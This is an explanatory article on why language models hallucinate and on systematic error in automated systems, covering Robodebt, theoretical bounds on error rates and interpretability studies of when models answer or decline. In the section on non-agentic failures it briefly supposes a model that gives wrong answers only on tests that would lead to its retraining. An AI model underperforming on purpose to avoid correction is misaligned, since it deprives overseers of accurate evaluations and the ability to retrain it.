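# Hallucination and Repeated Error in AI Systems: Failures Without Goals

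## What hallucination and systematic error mean

Some of the harm that AI systems do can be explained without any intention, good or bad. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can state a falsehood fluently and confidently, which researchers call hallucination. An automated decision system with a mistake in its design can repeat that mistake in every case that meets the same conditions, which statisticians call systematic error.

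Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give a small example of hallucination in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They asked DeepSeek-V3, a large language model developed in China, for the birthday of the paper's first author, Adam Tauman Kalai, and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts the model answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because Kalai's birthday is in autumn.

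From 2015, Australia's welfare agency made a systematic error with an automated process, later notorious as Robodebt, for finding people who had supposedly under-reported their wages while on benefits. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes how the process spread each person's income for the tax year evenly over the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported at the time. The even spread misstated the fortnightly income of anyone with irregular earnings, and people who could not disprove the gap got a demand for repayment. The error was systematic because the same arithmetic produced it each time.

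### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are short chunks of text. A common word may be a single token, while a rarer one is split into several. For example, a model can receive "DEEPSEEK" as D, EEP, SEE and K. Given a sequence of tokens, the model estimates the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The program picks one, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the calculation again.

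The program usually picks each token by a weighted lottery, known as sampling. Suppose that after the words "was born on 15" the model gives "June" a probability of 10% and "March" 9%. One run may continue with "June" and another with "March", and the reader of either sees only a date stated without any sign of doubt. A setting called temperature makes the odds more or less even. At its lowest value the program always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt gives the same answer nearly every time. No step in this process looks up a fact. The 2026 paper *A practical risk framework for large language model use* describes the output as plausible continuations rather than verified facts that the model has retrieved. A developer can connect a search engine, but the results enter the sequence as more tokens.

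The probabilities come from training. In the first stage, pretraining, the training program goes through an enormous body of text and adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its calculations, to raise the probability of each token that actually came next. The penalty for each token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it, which is about 0.7 for a probability of 50% and about 4.6 for 1%. Because the penalty measures how well the model's predictions match the text, it favors true statements only to the extent that the text is true.

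The result is a base model, which continues documents, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions. Post-training turns it into an assistant, using example conversations, people's ratings of its answers, or automatic rewards for answers that pass some check. This changes which continuations are probable, sometimes drastically, but the assistant still writes by picking one token after another.

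### False, or merely unsupported

Researchers disagree on what counts as a hallucination. *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them* (Horokh and Rizzo, 2026), notes on a lecture Kalai gave at MIT, uses the plainest definition: false information that a language model outputs. Applying this definition means checking the output against the facts.

In *HalluLens*, a set of hallucination tests, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) instead define a hallucination as output that is inconsistent with the model's training text or the input it received. They treat the truth of the output as a separate matter, which they call factuality. In their example, a model whose training text stops before the 2024 Summer Olympics names Tokyo as the latest host. The answer is wrong, but they would not call it a hallucination because it is consistent with the training text. They would, however, count a detail that a summary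 adds to the document as a hallucination, even if the detail happens to be true.

This distinction is useful because the remedies differ. A model trained on outdated text needs newer text, whereas a model that departs from its training text has some other fault. The distinction hardly matters, though, to someone who acts on the answer. It is also difficult to apply, because outsiders can rarely inspect a model's training text. Bang and colleagues use Wikipedia as a substitute, assuming that most advanced models have trained on it.

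A second disagreement concerns the words "intrinsic" and "extrinsic", which nearly every survey uses. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the prompt or a document given to the model. Kalai and colleagues asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3, although the word in the prompt has only one. The meaning of "extrinsic" has changed since earlier work on summarisation and translation, which used it for output that added something that could not be verified from the source. Bang and colleagues use it for output inconsistent with the training text, and Kalai and colleagues for output that contradicts either the training text or external reality. Two papers can therefore report "extrinsic hallucination rates" that measure different things.

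Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) avoid the dispute in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a later version of the birthday paper, by assuming a set of outputs that count as errors and proving results about any such set. Surveys tend to define hallucination broadly. Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2026), in *Hallucinations in LLMs*, include content that is factually incorrect, logically contradictory or fabricated without reliable grounding. A broad definition seems right when the concern is harm. A hallucination is then any plausible statement by a model that is false or unsupported by the model's sources, which may be the prompt, a document or the training text. Some writers also dispute the name and prefer "confabulation" or "bullshit".

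The looseness has affected what researchers measure. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, went through 91 papers on text models from five leading conferences between 2021 and 2025, all with "hallucination" in the title, and sorted them by definition:

| What the paper counts as a hallucination | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Any factual error, however confident or hesitant | 40% |
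| A confident or plausible error | 35% |
| Output unfaithful to a given document or context | 21% |
| Output that contradicts itself | 4% |

If the year is wrong, "I'm not sure, but maybe 1912" counts as a hallucination under the first definition but not under the second, because the reader can see that the answer is uncertain. Kim and colleagues argue for the second definition, and most of the field seems to agree in principle. They surveyed researchers who had been first author on a hallucination paper. Of the 24 who answered, 23 said that researchers should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty, but four said that their own work had done so.

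### Errors that cancel and errors that add up

Systematic error recurs in the same direction whenever the same conditions hold, whereas random error varies between attempts and tends to average out.

Suppose a woman earns A$400 in each of 13 fortnights while on benefits, then takes a better job and earns A$1,600 in each of the other 13. Her income for the year is A$26,000. A careless clerk copying her payslips for four of the benefit fortnights writes down 380, 430, 390 and 400. Three of the entries are wrong, but the four still average A$400. Spreading her yearly income evenly over 26 fortnights instead gives A$1,000 for each benefit fortnight, which is A$600 too much every time. Over the 13 benefit fortnights, she appears to have hidden A$7,800.

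Statisticians split the average squared error into the square of the bias, which is the average error, and the variance, which measures how much the errors vary around that average. The clerk's errors have a squared bias of 0 and a variance of 350. The even spread has a squared bias of 360,000 and a variance of 0.

If a thousand people were in her position, the clerks' slips would largely cancel out in the total, though a slip could still cost an individual money. The even spread would produce A$7.8 million of apparent hidden earnings. A second clerk would probably catch the first one's slip, but running the same calculation again returns the same A$1,000, which looks like confirmation.

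The phrase "whenever the same conditions hold" matters because spreading income evenly gives the right answer for anyone whose pay never changes. Few recipients with earnings were in that position. Peter Whiteford, who analysed government data for the royal commission on the scheme, reported on the tax-policy site Austaxpolicy that the share whose income stayed stable over the year ranged from under 3% on youth payments to 5–10% on parenting payments.

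Language models mix random and systematic error. In the letter-counting trials, the answer varied between 2 and 3, which is random error, but it was always too high, which is systematic error. In the birthday case, the date changed on each attempt, but the model always gave one, despite the instruction to answer only if it knew. Lowering the temperature would have made the model repeat one wrong date, so agreement between runs is weak evidence of truth. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (Müller, Steiger and colleagues, 2026) notes that a popular family of detectors, which sample several answers and flag disagreement, cannot detect when a model is consistently wrong.

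Rewording a question is a stronger check than repeating it. Kim and colleagues took questions that two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, had answered wrongly and asked them again with different wording, instructions and sampling settings. For 62% of the wrong answers, which were classed as recoverable, at least one variant produced the right answer. For 36%, classed as persistent, every variant failed and the model's answers never expressed doubt. When errors were flagged by seven detection methods that rely on signs of uncertainty, attempts to correct them succeeded for about 30% of the recoverable errors and about 4% of the persistent ones.

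A persistent error need not be the same wrong answer each time, so the birthday question could qualify even if the model gave a new date at every attempt. An error counts as "recoverable" after a single success. For the median recoverable question, only 17% of the rewordings worked with Gemma and 13% with Llama, which is weak evidence that the model had stored the fact reliably. Trying more rewordings can only shrink the persistent group, so 36% is an upper limit for these models and questions.

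### Calibration and abstention

Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. A weather forecaster, for example, is well calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain, and likewise for every other percentage. In OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which Kalai and colleagues reproduce, the base model was well calibrated, but reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that uses rewards, made it less so.

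A well-calibrated model can still be wrong nearly all the time. A model with no information about somebody's birthday might spread its probability evenly over 365 dates. Its confidence in each date is 1 in 365, and each date is right 1 time in 365, so its calibration is perfect. If the program samples a date and prints it, the answer has a 99.7% chance of being wrong, and nothing in it shows the model's uncertainty. Müller and colleagues note that calibration is a property of a model's internal probabilities and does not by itself reach the user.

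A model can use its confidence to decide when to abstain, which means declining to answer, for instance by saying "I don't know". A developer might want a model to answer only when its confidence exceeds 75%. That works as intended only if the model is right about three times in four when its confidence is 75%, so sensible abstention depends on calibration. Because a model can abstain, it can in principle avoid falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues describe a trivial system that never hallucinates but is of very little use. It has a database of fixed questions and a calculator, so it can give the chemical symbol for gold and work out 3 + 8, and it responds "I don't know" to everything else. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a plain-language summary of the research, likewise rejects the claim that hallucinations are inevitable, because models can abstain.

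A model that abstains more often can give fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones. Bang and colleagues tested models from 2024 on short questions drawn from Wikipedia. GPT-4o declined 4% of the questions and got 45% of the rest wrong, while Llama 3.1 405B declined 57% and got 27% of the rest wrong. Per hundred questions, GPT-4o gave 53 right answers and 43 wrong ones, compared with 32 right and 12 wrong for Llama. Ranking the two by right answers puts GPT-4o first even though it gave more than three times as many wrong answers, so a single accuracy figure is a poor measure of hallucination.

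Whether a model abstains can depend on a few words in the prompt. When Kim and colleagues added an instruction to say "I don't know" if uncertain to their prompt variants, errors that the model repeated without expressing doubt fell from 36% of wrong answers to 4%. Errors where it expressed uncertainty under at least one variant rose from 2% to 32%. Because a single variant was enough to count, this change does not mean that the model would have abstained on the original question. The seven uncertainty-based detectors missed, on average, half of the errors that the model still gave confidently, with wide differences between methods. These results come from two small models, and larger ones may behave differently.

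### Failures that need no goals to explain them

A failure is non-agentic if one can explain it without saying that the system wanted or intended anything. Division by the number of fortnights fully explains the false debts. The birthday error came from the training text, the probabilities that training produced and the random draw that picked a date. Neither explanation depends on the system gaining anything from the error. If a model gave wrong answers only on tests where a right answer would lead its developer to retrain it, an explanation that left out the effect of those answers would miss the pattern. Describing the model as having a goal would then begin to be justified.

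The term describes the explanation of a single failure and does not imply that the system lacks goals in every respect. A model that works for hours to repair software may be easiest to describe as pursuing an aim, yet it can still misstate a birthday for reasons unrelated to that aim. Kalai and colleagues compare language models to students who bluff in an exam, which can blur this distinction because people bluff on purpose. Their mathematical argument requires only a scoring rule under which a guess earns more on average than a blank.

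The term also doesn't cover the conduct of people involved with the system. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that two Australian officials had intentionally misled others about the debt scheme, one while the government was preparing it and the other during an ombudsman's investigation. Their conduct needs to be explained by their intentions, unlike the output of the averaging software.

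## Why learning from text produces false statements

A base model trained on error-free text can still state falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues proved this in their 2025 paper by comparing two tasks, writing a valid statement and recognising one. A model whose probabilities do not separate true statements from false ones will write false ones, and the proof gives a minimum error rate. Real training text also contains many mistakes that a model can copy, so actual error rates may well be higher.

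### From recognising to writing

The proof starts with a set of plausible strings, meaning text that a reader could take seriously, and divides it into valid strings, V, and errors, E. For a question about one person's birthday, the right date is valid and the other 364 are errors. The training text follows a probability distribution that gives errors zero probability. The base model's error rate, err, is the total probability that the model gives to errors.

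Kalai and colleagues then define a classification task called "Is-It-Valid", which is to label each test string as valid or not. Half of the strings come from the training distribution, so they are valid. The other half are errors picked uniformly at random.

The base model can itself serve as the classifier. The rule labels a string valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. For birthdays, the threshold is 1/364. The misclassification rate, err_iiv, is the share of test strings that this rule labels wrongly.

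The rule can mislabel an error as valid. Each error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the rule mislabels it only if the model writes it with a probability of more than 1/|E|. Each mislabelled error therefore adds at least twice as much to the model's error rate as to the rule's misclassification rate.

The rule can also fail by rejecting valid strings. Suppose that the valid strings below the threshold make up 20% of the training text, and therefore 10% of the test. A calibrated model also puts about 20% of its own probability below the threshold. Little of that can go to valid strings, because there are few of them and each gets at most 1/|E|. Nearly all of it must go to errors, so here too the error rate is about twice the misclassification rate. Together these two cases give the bound:

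err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The term |V|/|E| is the number of valid strings divided by the number of errors, which is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration at the threshold 1/|E|. It is the gap between the share of the model's own output that scores above this threshold and the share of the training text that does.

### The bound applied to birthdays

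Suppose a model has learned the birthdays that 80% of questions ask about and spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates for the rest. For the people in the remaining 20%, every date gets 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364, so the rule rejects them all. That is correct for the wrong dates and incorrect for the right one. Since right dates make up half of the test, the rule mislabels half of the strings for 20% of questions, and err_iiv is 0.10. The bound becomes:

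err ≥ 2 × 0.10 − 1/364 − δ ≈ 0.197 − δ

In this example δ is zero, and the model's true error rate is 20% × 364/365, or about 0.199, so the bound is almost exact. Counting "I don't know" as a second valid answer to each question lowers the bound to about 0.195.

Pretraining tends to make δ small, which matters because the bound would mean little if δ were usually large. Suppose that 80% of the training text scores above the threshold but only 75% of the model's output does. Multiplying all the probabilities above the threshold by a factor slightly greater than 1, and shrinking the others to compensate, would lower the average penalty in training. Kalai and colleagues show that δ equals how steeply the penalty changes as that factor moves away from 1. Training keeps reducing the penalty, so a model flexible enough to make this adjustment should end up with δ near zero. The argument doesn't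 depend on the type of network or on writing one token at a time.

A model may misclassify statements because it lacks information or because it is too crude for the task. Trigram models, common in the 1980s and 1990s, predicted each word from the two before it. "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" end in the same two words, so a trigram model cannot favor "her mind" after the first and "his mind" after the second. It must therefore be wrong at least half the time. Kalai and colleagues also attribute the miscounted Ds in "DEEPSEEK" to a crude model, because DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering, spelled the word letter by letter and counted correctly.

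### Facts that appear once

No rule determines a person's birthday, so a model can learn it only from text that states it. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) gives the example of *The Shining*, which came out in 1977, though nothing about the book implies that year. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) calls such facts arbitrary and contrasts them with systematic facts, such as 572 being less than 120,523, which a model can get right by learning a rule.

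Nobody can directly count the arbitrary facts missing from the training text, but a method that Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953 gives an estimate. Suppose a collector has caught 100 butterflies, and 20 of them are the only one of their species in the collection. Good-Turing estimation gives a chance of about 20% that the next butterfly belongs to a new species. To see why, set one of the 100 aside at random. Its species is absent from the other 99 exactly when it was the only one of its kind, which happens 20% of the time.

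The same reasoning applies to facts. If 20% of the birthday statements in the training text are about people whose birthday appears only once, then about 20% of future birthday statements will be about people whose birthday never appeared in that text. A calibrated base model still gives dates for these people as often as the text would, and nearly all of those dates are wrong. The expected error rate on birthday questions is therefore at least about 20%.

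This 20%, called the singleton rate, is a share of statements rather than of people. Suppose the training text contains 1,000 birthday statements, 200 about people who each appear once and 800 about 20 celebrities. The singleton rate is 20%, even though 200 of the 220 people appear only once. The predicted error rate likewise applies to questions that mention each person in the same proportion as the training text does. Someone who asks mainly about obscure people should expect a far higher error rate.

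Kalai and Vempala proved the original result for a model that writes without a prompt. They assumed that the training text contains no falsehoods and that unseen statements are, on average, equally likely to be true. The 2025 paper added prompts and "I don't know" answers. With N training examples, its version holds with a probability of at least 99%:

err ≥ singleton rate − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

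Here |E| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. For birthdays with a singleton rate of 20%, the minimum error rate is about 0.189 − δ with a billion examples, but only 0.077 − δ with a million. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated algorithm whose error rate is at most slightly above the singleton rate, so nobody can prove a much higher minimum.

More text may not solve the problem. Kalai and Vempala note that in many kinds of data, a constant fraction of items appears only once, however large the collection grows. But their argument gives no statistical reason for errors on facts that the text repeats. Books and articles usually appear in many catalogues and reference lists, so invented references, among the most notorious hallucinations, need another explanation. Kalai and Vempala suggest that a model may lack the capacity to store every title.

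The singleton rate is better for comparing types of facts than for predicting a particular model's error rate. In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) considered turning the original bound into an exact formula. The weights on the singleton rate and on miscalibration varied greatly with the model and the data, so they settled for a qualitative relationship.

### Breadth against validity

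Another line of research makes no assumptions about probabilities. *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) describes a game in which a "language" is any infinite set of strings. An opponent secretly picks one language from a possibly infinite list and reveals its strings one at a time in any order. After each one, the algorithm must produce a new string from the same language, without being told whether it has succeeded. Mark Gold showed in 1967 that for many such lists, no algorithm can reliably identify the opponent's language. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that an algorithm can still always reach a point after which every string it produces belongs to the language.

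The algorithm may reach the point of producing only valid strings by making its output very narrow. Suppose the list has two languages, all strings and all strings of even length, and every example so far has an even length. Another even-length string is safe because it is valid in both languages, but if the opponent picked "all strings", the algorithm leaves out every odd-length one. A single odd-length example would rule out the even-length language. With an infinite list of languages, the algorithm may have to keep narrowing its output forever.

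Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, proved that a model often cannot produce every valid string it has not seen without also producing invalid ones, however many examples it is given. This holds for any model that writes token by token when Gold's task is impossible on the list of possible languages. The proof is by contradiction. For such a model, one can compute whether it could ever produce a given string. If its output matched the language exactly, an algorithm could use this test to determine which strings belong to the language and so identify the language, which contradicts the assumption that Gold's task is impossible.

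The trade-off looks milder in newer results that don't require perfect coverage. Kleinberg and Wei (2025), in *Density Measures for Language Generation*, found an algorithm that eventually generates only valid strings and still covers a positive share of the language. Kleinberg and Wei (2026), in *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation*, report a guarantee of half the language when the strings have a fixed ranking, for example by importance. No algorithm can guarantee more in this game, because the opponent can reveal about half of the strings before the algorithm generates them. If the algorithm must cover every large region of the language, not just a share of the whole, the guarantee falls to zero for some lists.

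All of this assumes that the algorithm sees only valid examples. Kalavasis and colleagues showed that, for any list, full coverage without errors becomes possible if the algorithm also sees invalid strings marked as such. Falsehoods in ordinary text are seldom labeled, but people who rate a model's answers in post-training do label them. The game is also a poor guide to error rates, because the algorithm only has to produce valid output eventually, and in general there is no fixed limit on how many errors it can make before then.

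### Questions built to defeat every model

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) makes the broadest claim. It uses the diagonal argument, with which Georg Cantor showed that some infinite sets are larger than others. The paper numbers the models on a list, which can be infinite as long as a computer could generate it, and numbers all possible questions. It then defines the correct answer to question 1 as something other than model 1's answer, the correct answer to question 2 as something other than model 2's, and so on. Every model on the list therefore gets at least one question wrong.

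A small change makes the result stronger. If the correct answer to question 100 differs from every answer the first 100 models give, and the same holds for every other number, then model 100 is wrong on question 100 and every later question. Each model is therefore wrong on infinitely many questions, however its developers trained it.

The proof is sound, but it defines the "correct answers" specifically to contradict the models' outputs, so it does not show that any particular fact about birthdays or chemistry is impossible for a model to learn. Its definition of hallucination is also strict, because each question has exactly one correct output and "I don't know" counts as a hallucination unless it is that output.

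*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) uses a similar construction to conclude that hallucination is "pervasive rather than exceptional", but this does not follow, because infinitely many questions can still be a negligible share of what people ask. For example, a model that failed on every question longer than a million words would fail on infinitely many questions, but hardly anyone would notice. In *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) proved that enough good training data can bring the probability of hallucination arbitrarily close to zero, even though the diagonal argument still holds.

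Their theorem offers limited reassurance because it assumes no pattern that would let a model infer one answer from another. The data would have to cover nearly every question people are likely to ask, and no collection of text does that for arbitrary facts. The practical obstacle is missing information, as in the singleton result, rather than the limits of computation.

### Saying anything new

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, conclude that a model that gave up calibration to avoid hallucination would also have to give up saying anything new. They define innovation as giving some probability to statements that are absent from the training text. If the training text is all true, a model that only repeats it cannot state a falsehood, so hallucination requires innovation.

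The reverse holds with high probability under two assumptions that Das and Srivastava take from Kalai and Vempala. True statements must be rare among all possible statements, and the training text must give no reason to think one unseen statement is more likely to be true than another. If at most one unseen statement in 1,000 is true, at least 99.9% of the model's new output is false on average. A model that spreads probability over many new statements puts most of it on false ones, and a model that concentrates it on a single new statement has very probably picked a false one. Training on more text does not fix this if the model keeps producing new statements.

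The assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true is reasonable for birthdays but not for arithmetic. A model that has learned to add can correctly add two numbers it has never seen together, so innovation, in the ordinary sense of the word, need not produce falsehoods.

Das and Srivastava also ran a small experiment with models trained on 2,350 customer reviews to predict each word from the one to six words before it. The more often a model wrote sentences that were not in the training data, the more often it hallucinated, according to both human labels and four language models acting as judges. However, the judges decided only whether a sentence could be a review, so the experiment is weak evidence about factual errors.

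### Is hallucination inevitable?

If the model that has learned the birthdays behind 80% of questions now answers "I don't know" to the rest, it makes no errors. This is consistent with the bound. δ has risen from 0 to 0.20 because all of the model's output now scores above the threshold, compared with 80% of the training text. Subtracting 0.20 puts the minimum error rate below zero, so the bound allows a model with no errors.

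A model that admits it does not know an answer fits its training text less well, because people who do not know somebody's birthday seldom write that down. Pretraining penalises this mismatch, but post-training need not. Kalai and colleagues therefore call hallucinations inevitable only for base models, and even a base model would be an exception if it recited error-free training text. Kalai and Vempala had already warned against taking their theorem to mean that hallucination is inevitable.

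A model can also avoid some false statements by looking facts up. Kalai and Vempala point out that a database can help even if it contains only the training text, since the model may not have retained all of that text. But a database cannot supply a fact that nobody recorded, and searching the web does not help a model count letters. When a search finds nothing, the model still has to abstain to avoid a false statement, but the usual ways of grading models reward guessing.

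Hallucination is therefore inevitable for a calibrated base model that has to produce arbitrary facts missing from its training text. It is also inevitable for any model asked every conceivable question, but that result is unimportant. None of these theorems sets a minimum error rate above zero for a chatbot that can abstain or search.

### Errors despite having the facts

Models also get facts wrong that they can state correctly when asked directly. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, July 2026) tested this with 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. Each question gave a short biography that fitted both scientists and one detail that ruled out one of them. In the paper's example, the model must choose between Enrico Fermi and Albert Einstein for a physicist who "did not formulate the theory of special relativity".

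The models could not search the web. Hu and colleagues also asked about the deciding detail separately for each scientist, to check whether the model had the relevant facts. In another version of the test, they put both scientists' profiles in the prompt.

| Model and setting | Wrong with names only | Wrong with profiles supplied | Share of names-only errors where the model had both facts |
|---|---|---|---|
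| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low thinking | 23.9% | 0.2% | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high thinking | 6.2% | 0% | 36% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, no reasoning | 37.2% | 3.4% | 55% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning | 10.6% | 0% | 45% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, low thinking | 2.5% | 0% | 78% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, high thinking | 3.1% | 0% | 80% |
| GPT-5.2, low thinking | 11.8% | 0% | 58% |
| GPT-5.2, high thinking | 10.3% | 0% | 53% |

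In six of the eight settings, the model made most of its errors after answering both factual questions correctly, so missing facts cannot account for those errors. More reasoning helped Claude and DeepSeek a great deal, GPT a little and Gemini not at all. Supplying the profiles nearly eliminated the errors.

Hu and colleagues attribute the errors to learned priors, meaning associations so common in the training text that they outweigh the detail that decides the answer. In their mathematical model, the wrong answer becomes more likely as the misleading association becomes more common in the training text relative to the correct one. But the model assumes that the prompt does not change the relative odds of the two answers, which comes close to assuming the conclusion. They also had no access to the training text, so they could not measure how common any association was.

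In every setting Hu and colleagues tested, models erred less often when the wrong scientist was the more famous one. GPT-5.2 with high thinking, for example, was wrong on 8.2% of those questions and 13.5% of the others. If models simply favored famous names, the pattern would be reversed. Hu and colleagues infer that the misleading associations link a person to something specific, such as an award or an institution.

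Similar errors appeared when the prompt contained all the information the model needed. One example is the question of whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 meters away. Many models recommend walking, which leaves the car at home. On 500 everyday questions of this type, the error rates were 3.6% for Gemini, 8.8% for GPT, 16.2% for Claude and 36.4% for DeepSeek.

These rates do not apply to ordinary use, because the questions were designed to make a wrong answer tempting. Gemini also helped write the scientist questions, which may have raised its score. Still, all four model families do seem to have made errors on facts they had learned, and neither the singleton rate nor a larger collection of text would explain those errors.

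Such errors are also hard to detect from signs of uncertainty. Hu and colleagues tested three uncertainty-based detectors on a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. Given one wrong and one right answer to the scientist questions, the detectors rated the wrong one as more suspect only 53–58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A checker that could compare the answer with both scientists' profiles was right 99% of the time.

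## How a network comes to answer instead of declining

A reply that begins "I'm sorry, but I don't have" will probably end as a refusal, while one that begins with a date or a name will probably state something as fact. The network's calculation just before the first word therefore strongly affects whether it answers or declines. Researchers have traced parts of that calculation in several models, and they can sometimes turn a refusal into an invented answer, or the reverse, by changing numbers inside the network.

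### Layers, features and interventions

A language model represents each token of a prompt as a long list of numbers, the hidden state, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads and a feed-forward block, or MLP (multi-layer perceptron). The attention heads move information between tokens, for instance from a person's name to the end of a question. The MLP works on each token separately and consists of thousands of simple units called neurons. Both add their outputs to the hidden state. After the last layer, the program turns the final token's hidden state into a score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary, then converts the logits into probabilities for the next token.

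Single neurons are hard to interpret because most respond to several unrelated things. Researchers look instead for features, which are patterns in the network's activity that correspond to something a person can name, such as basketball. They can find these with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild each hidden state from a few patterns in a large dictionary. They label a pattern by reading the texts in which it is active, so the label is their interpretation.

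A feature that is active whenever a model declines might cause the refusal or merely accompany it. To find out, researchers strengthen the feature or switch it off while the model is running and see whether the output changes.

### Recognising a name

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked Gemma 2, Google's family of small open models, about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They classed an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. Across all four types, some features were active almost only on known entities and others almost only on unknown ones. For example, "12 Angry Men" activated a known-entity feature, and "20 Angry Men" activated an unknown-entity feature.

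These features affect whether the model answers. When Ferrando and colleagues strengthened the unknown-entity feature in the assistant version of Gemma 2 2B, the model declined nearly every question about unknown entities, as well as a question about a famous basketball player. When they stopped the network from producing that feature, it refused much less often. Strengthening the known-entity feature reduced refusals only slightly overall, but it made the model invent details about Wilson Brown, a non-existent player it had previously declined to discuss.

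The unknown-entity feature also interferes with recall. Certain attention heads carry facts from a name to the end of the question, and they attended less to the name when the feature was strongly active. Ferrando and colleagues found the features in the base model, so post-training seems to have connected refusal to an existing form of recognition.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024. When they gave it the plain text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it continued with "Pickleball". When they instead asked which sport he plays, as a user would, it apologised and said it could find no record of such a sports figure.

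In the second case, features related to sport raised the probability of naming a sport. The question-and-answer format also activated a group of "can't answer" features, which raised the probability of an apology. These features appear to be active by default whenever a user asks something. Features for unfamiliar names strengthened them and nothing suppressed them, so the reply began with an apology.

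The name Michael Jordan activates features specific to him, which in turn activate "known answer" features. These suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model outputs "Basketball". Lindsey and colleagues tested this account by artificially activating the "known answer" features for Michael Batkin. The model then output a seemingly random sport, in one case chess.

Not every model has an effective default of this kind. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) measures whether models recognise names. It found that some models often decline when asked about little-known names, while others always produce a confident biography.

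### A familiar name without the fact

The mechanism in Claude can fail when the model has learned a name but not the fact it is asked for. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude 3.5 Haiku gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper he did not write. It declined to name a paper by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher and one of Lindsey's co-authors.

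Karpathy's name activated some of the "known answer" features, though more weakly than Jordan's did. That was apparently enough to suppress the refusal, and the model produced a plausible title from his field. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed those features strongly, the model eventually declined. This mechanism accounts for at least one false reference, a kind of error that the singleton rate does not explain.

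This mechanism is only part of the explanation. Activating the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan, and the interventions that worked were much stronger than the features' normal activity. Lindsey and colleagues also report that their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) looked for errors of this type on a larger scale. They gave Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, 12,293 factual prompts, such as "Barack Obama was born in the city of". They then blocked attention from the name and measured how much the model's predictions changed. They called a wrong answer an associated hallucination if it depended on the name more than correct answers did on average. "Chicago" would be an example, because the training text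 often links Obama with that city.

About 16% of the wrong answers were associated. Associated wrong answers made up 1% of all answers about the least popular subjects, measured by Wikipedia page views, and 14% of all answers about the most popular. Other wrong answers fell from 94% to 34%, but were still more common than associated ones even for the most popular subjects.

The associated errors were much harder to detect. Detectors are usually scored by AUROC, the probability that a detector rates a random wrong answer as more suspect than a random right one, so 0.5 is chance. Detectors scored 0.86–0.93 on the other errors but only 0.48–0.69 on associated ones. Training the model to decline also worked less well on associated errors, where the refusal rate was 33%, compared with 82% for the others. Cheang and colleagues conclude that the hidden state mainly reflects whether the model is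 recalling something about the subject, not whether the result is true.

### Answering early, correcting late

Apart from names, a false premise or a missing document can also make a question unanswerable. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on three benchmarks. One has questions with no definite answer, another has passages that do not contain the answer, and the third has multi-step questions with a necessary document removed. Each also includes answerable questions.

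For each question x, they compared the highest logit among tokens that begin an answer with the highest among tokens that begin a refusal:

Δ(x) = highest answer logit − highest refusal logit

If Δ(x) is zero or more, the model leans towards answering. On one unanswerable question, Qwen 3.5 4B had a Δ(x) of +3.25. Since probabilities grow exponentially with logits, its top answer token was about 26 times as probable as its top refusal token. Across the models, the sign of Δ(x) correctly predicted whether the full reply would answer or decline in 97.6% of cases.

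The margin Δ(x) was usually lower for unanswerable questions, with an average AUROC of 0.81, so the final hidden state carries information about answerability. But Δ(x) still favored answering on 27% of unanswerable questions. This share ranged from 11% for Qwen 3.5 9B to 41% for Gemma 3 4B.

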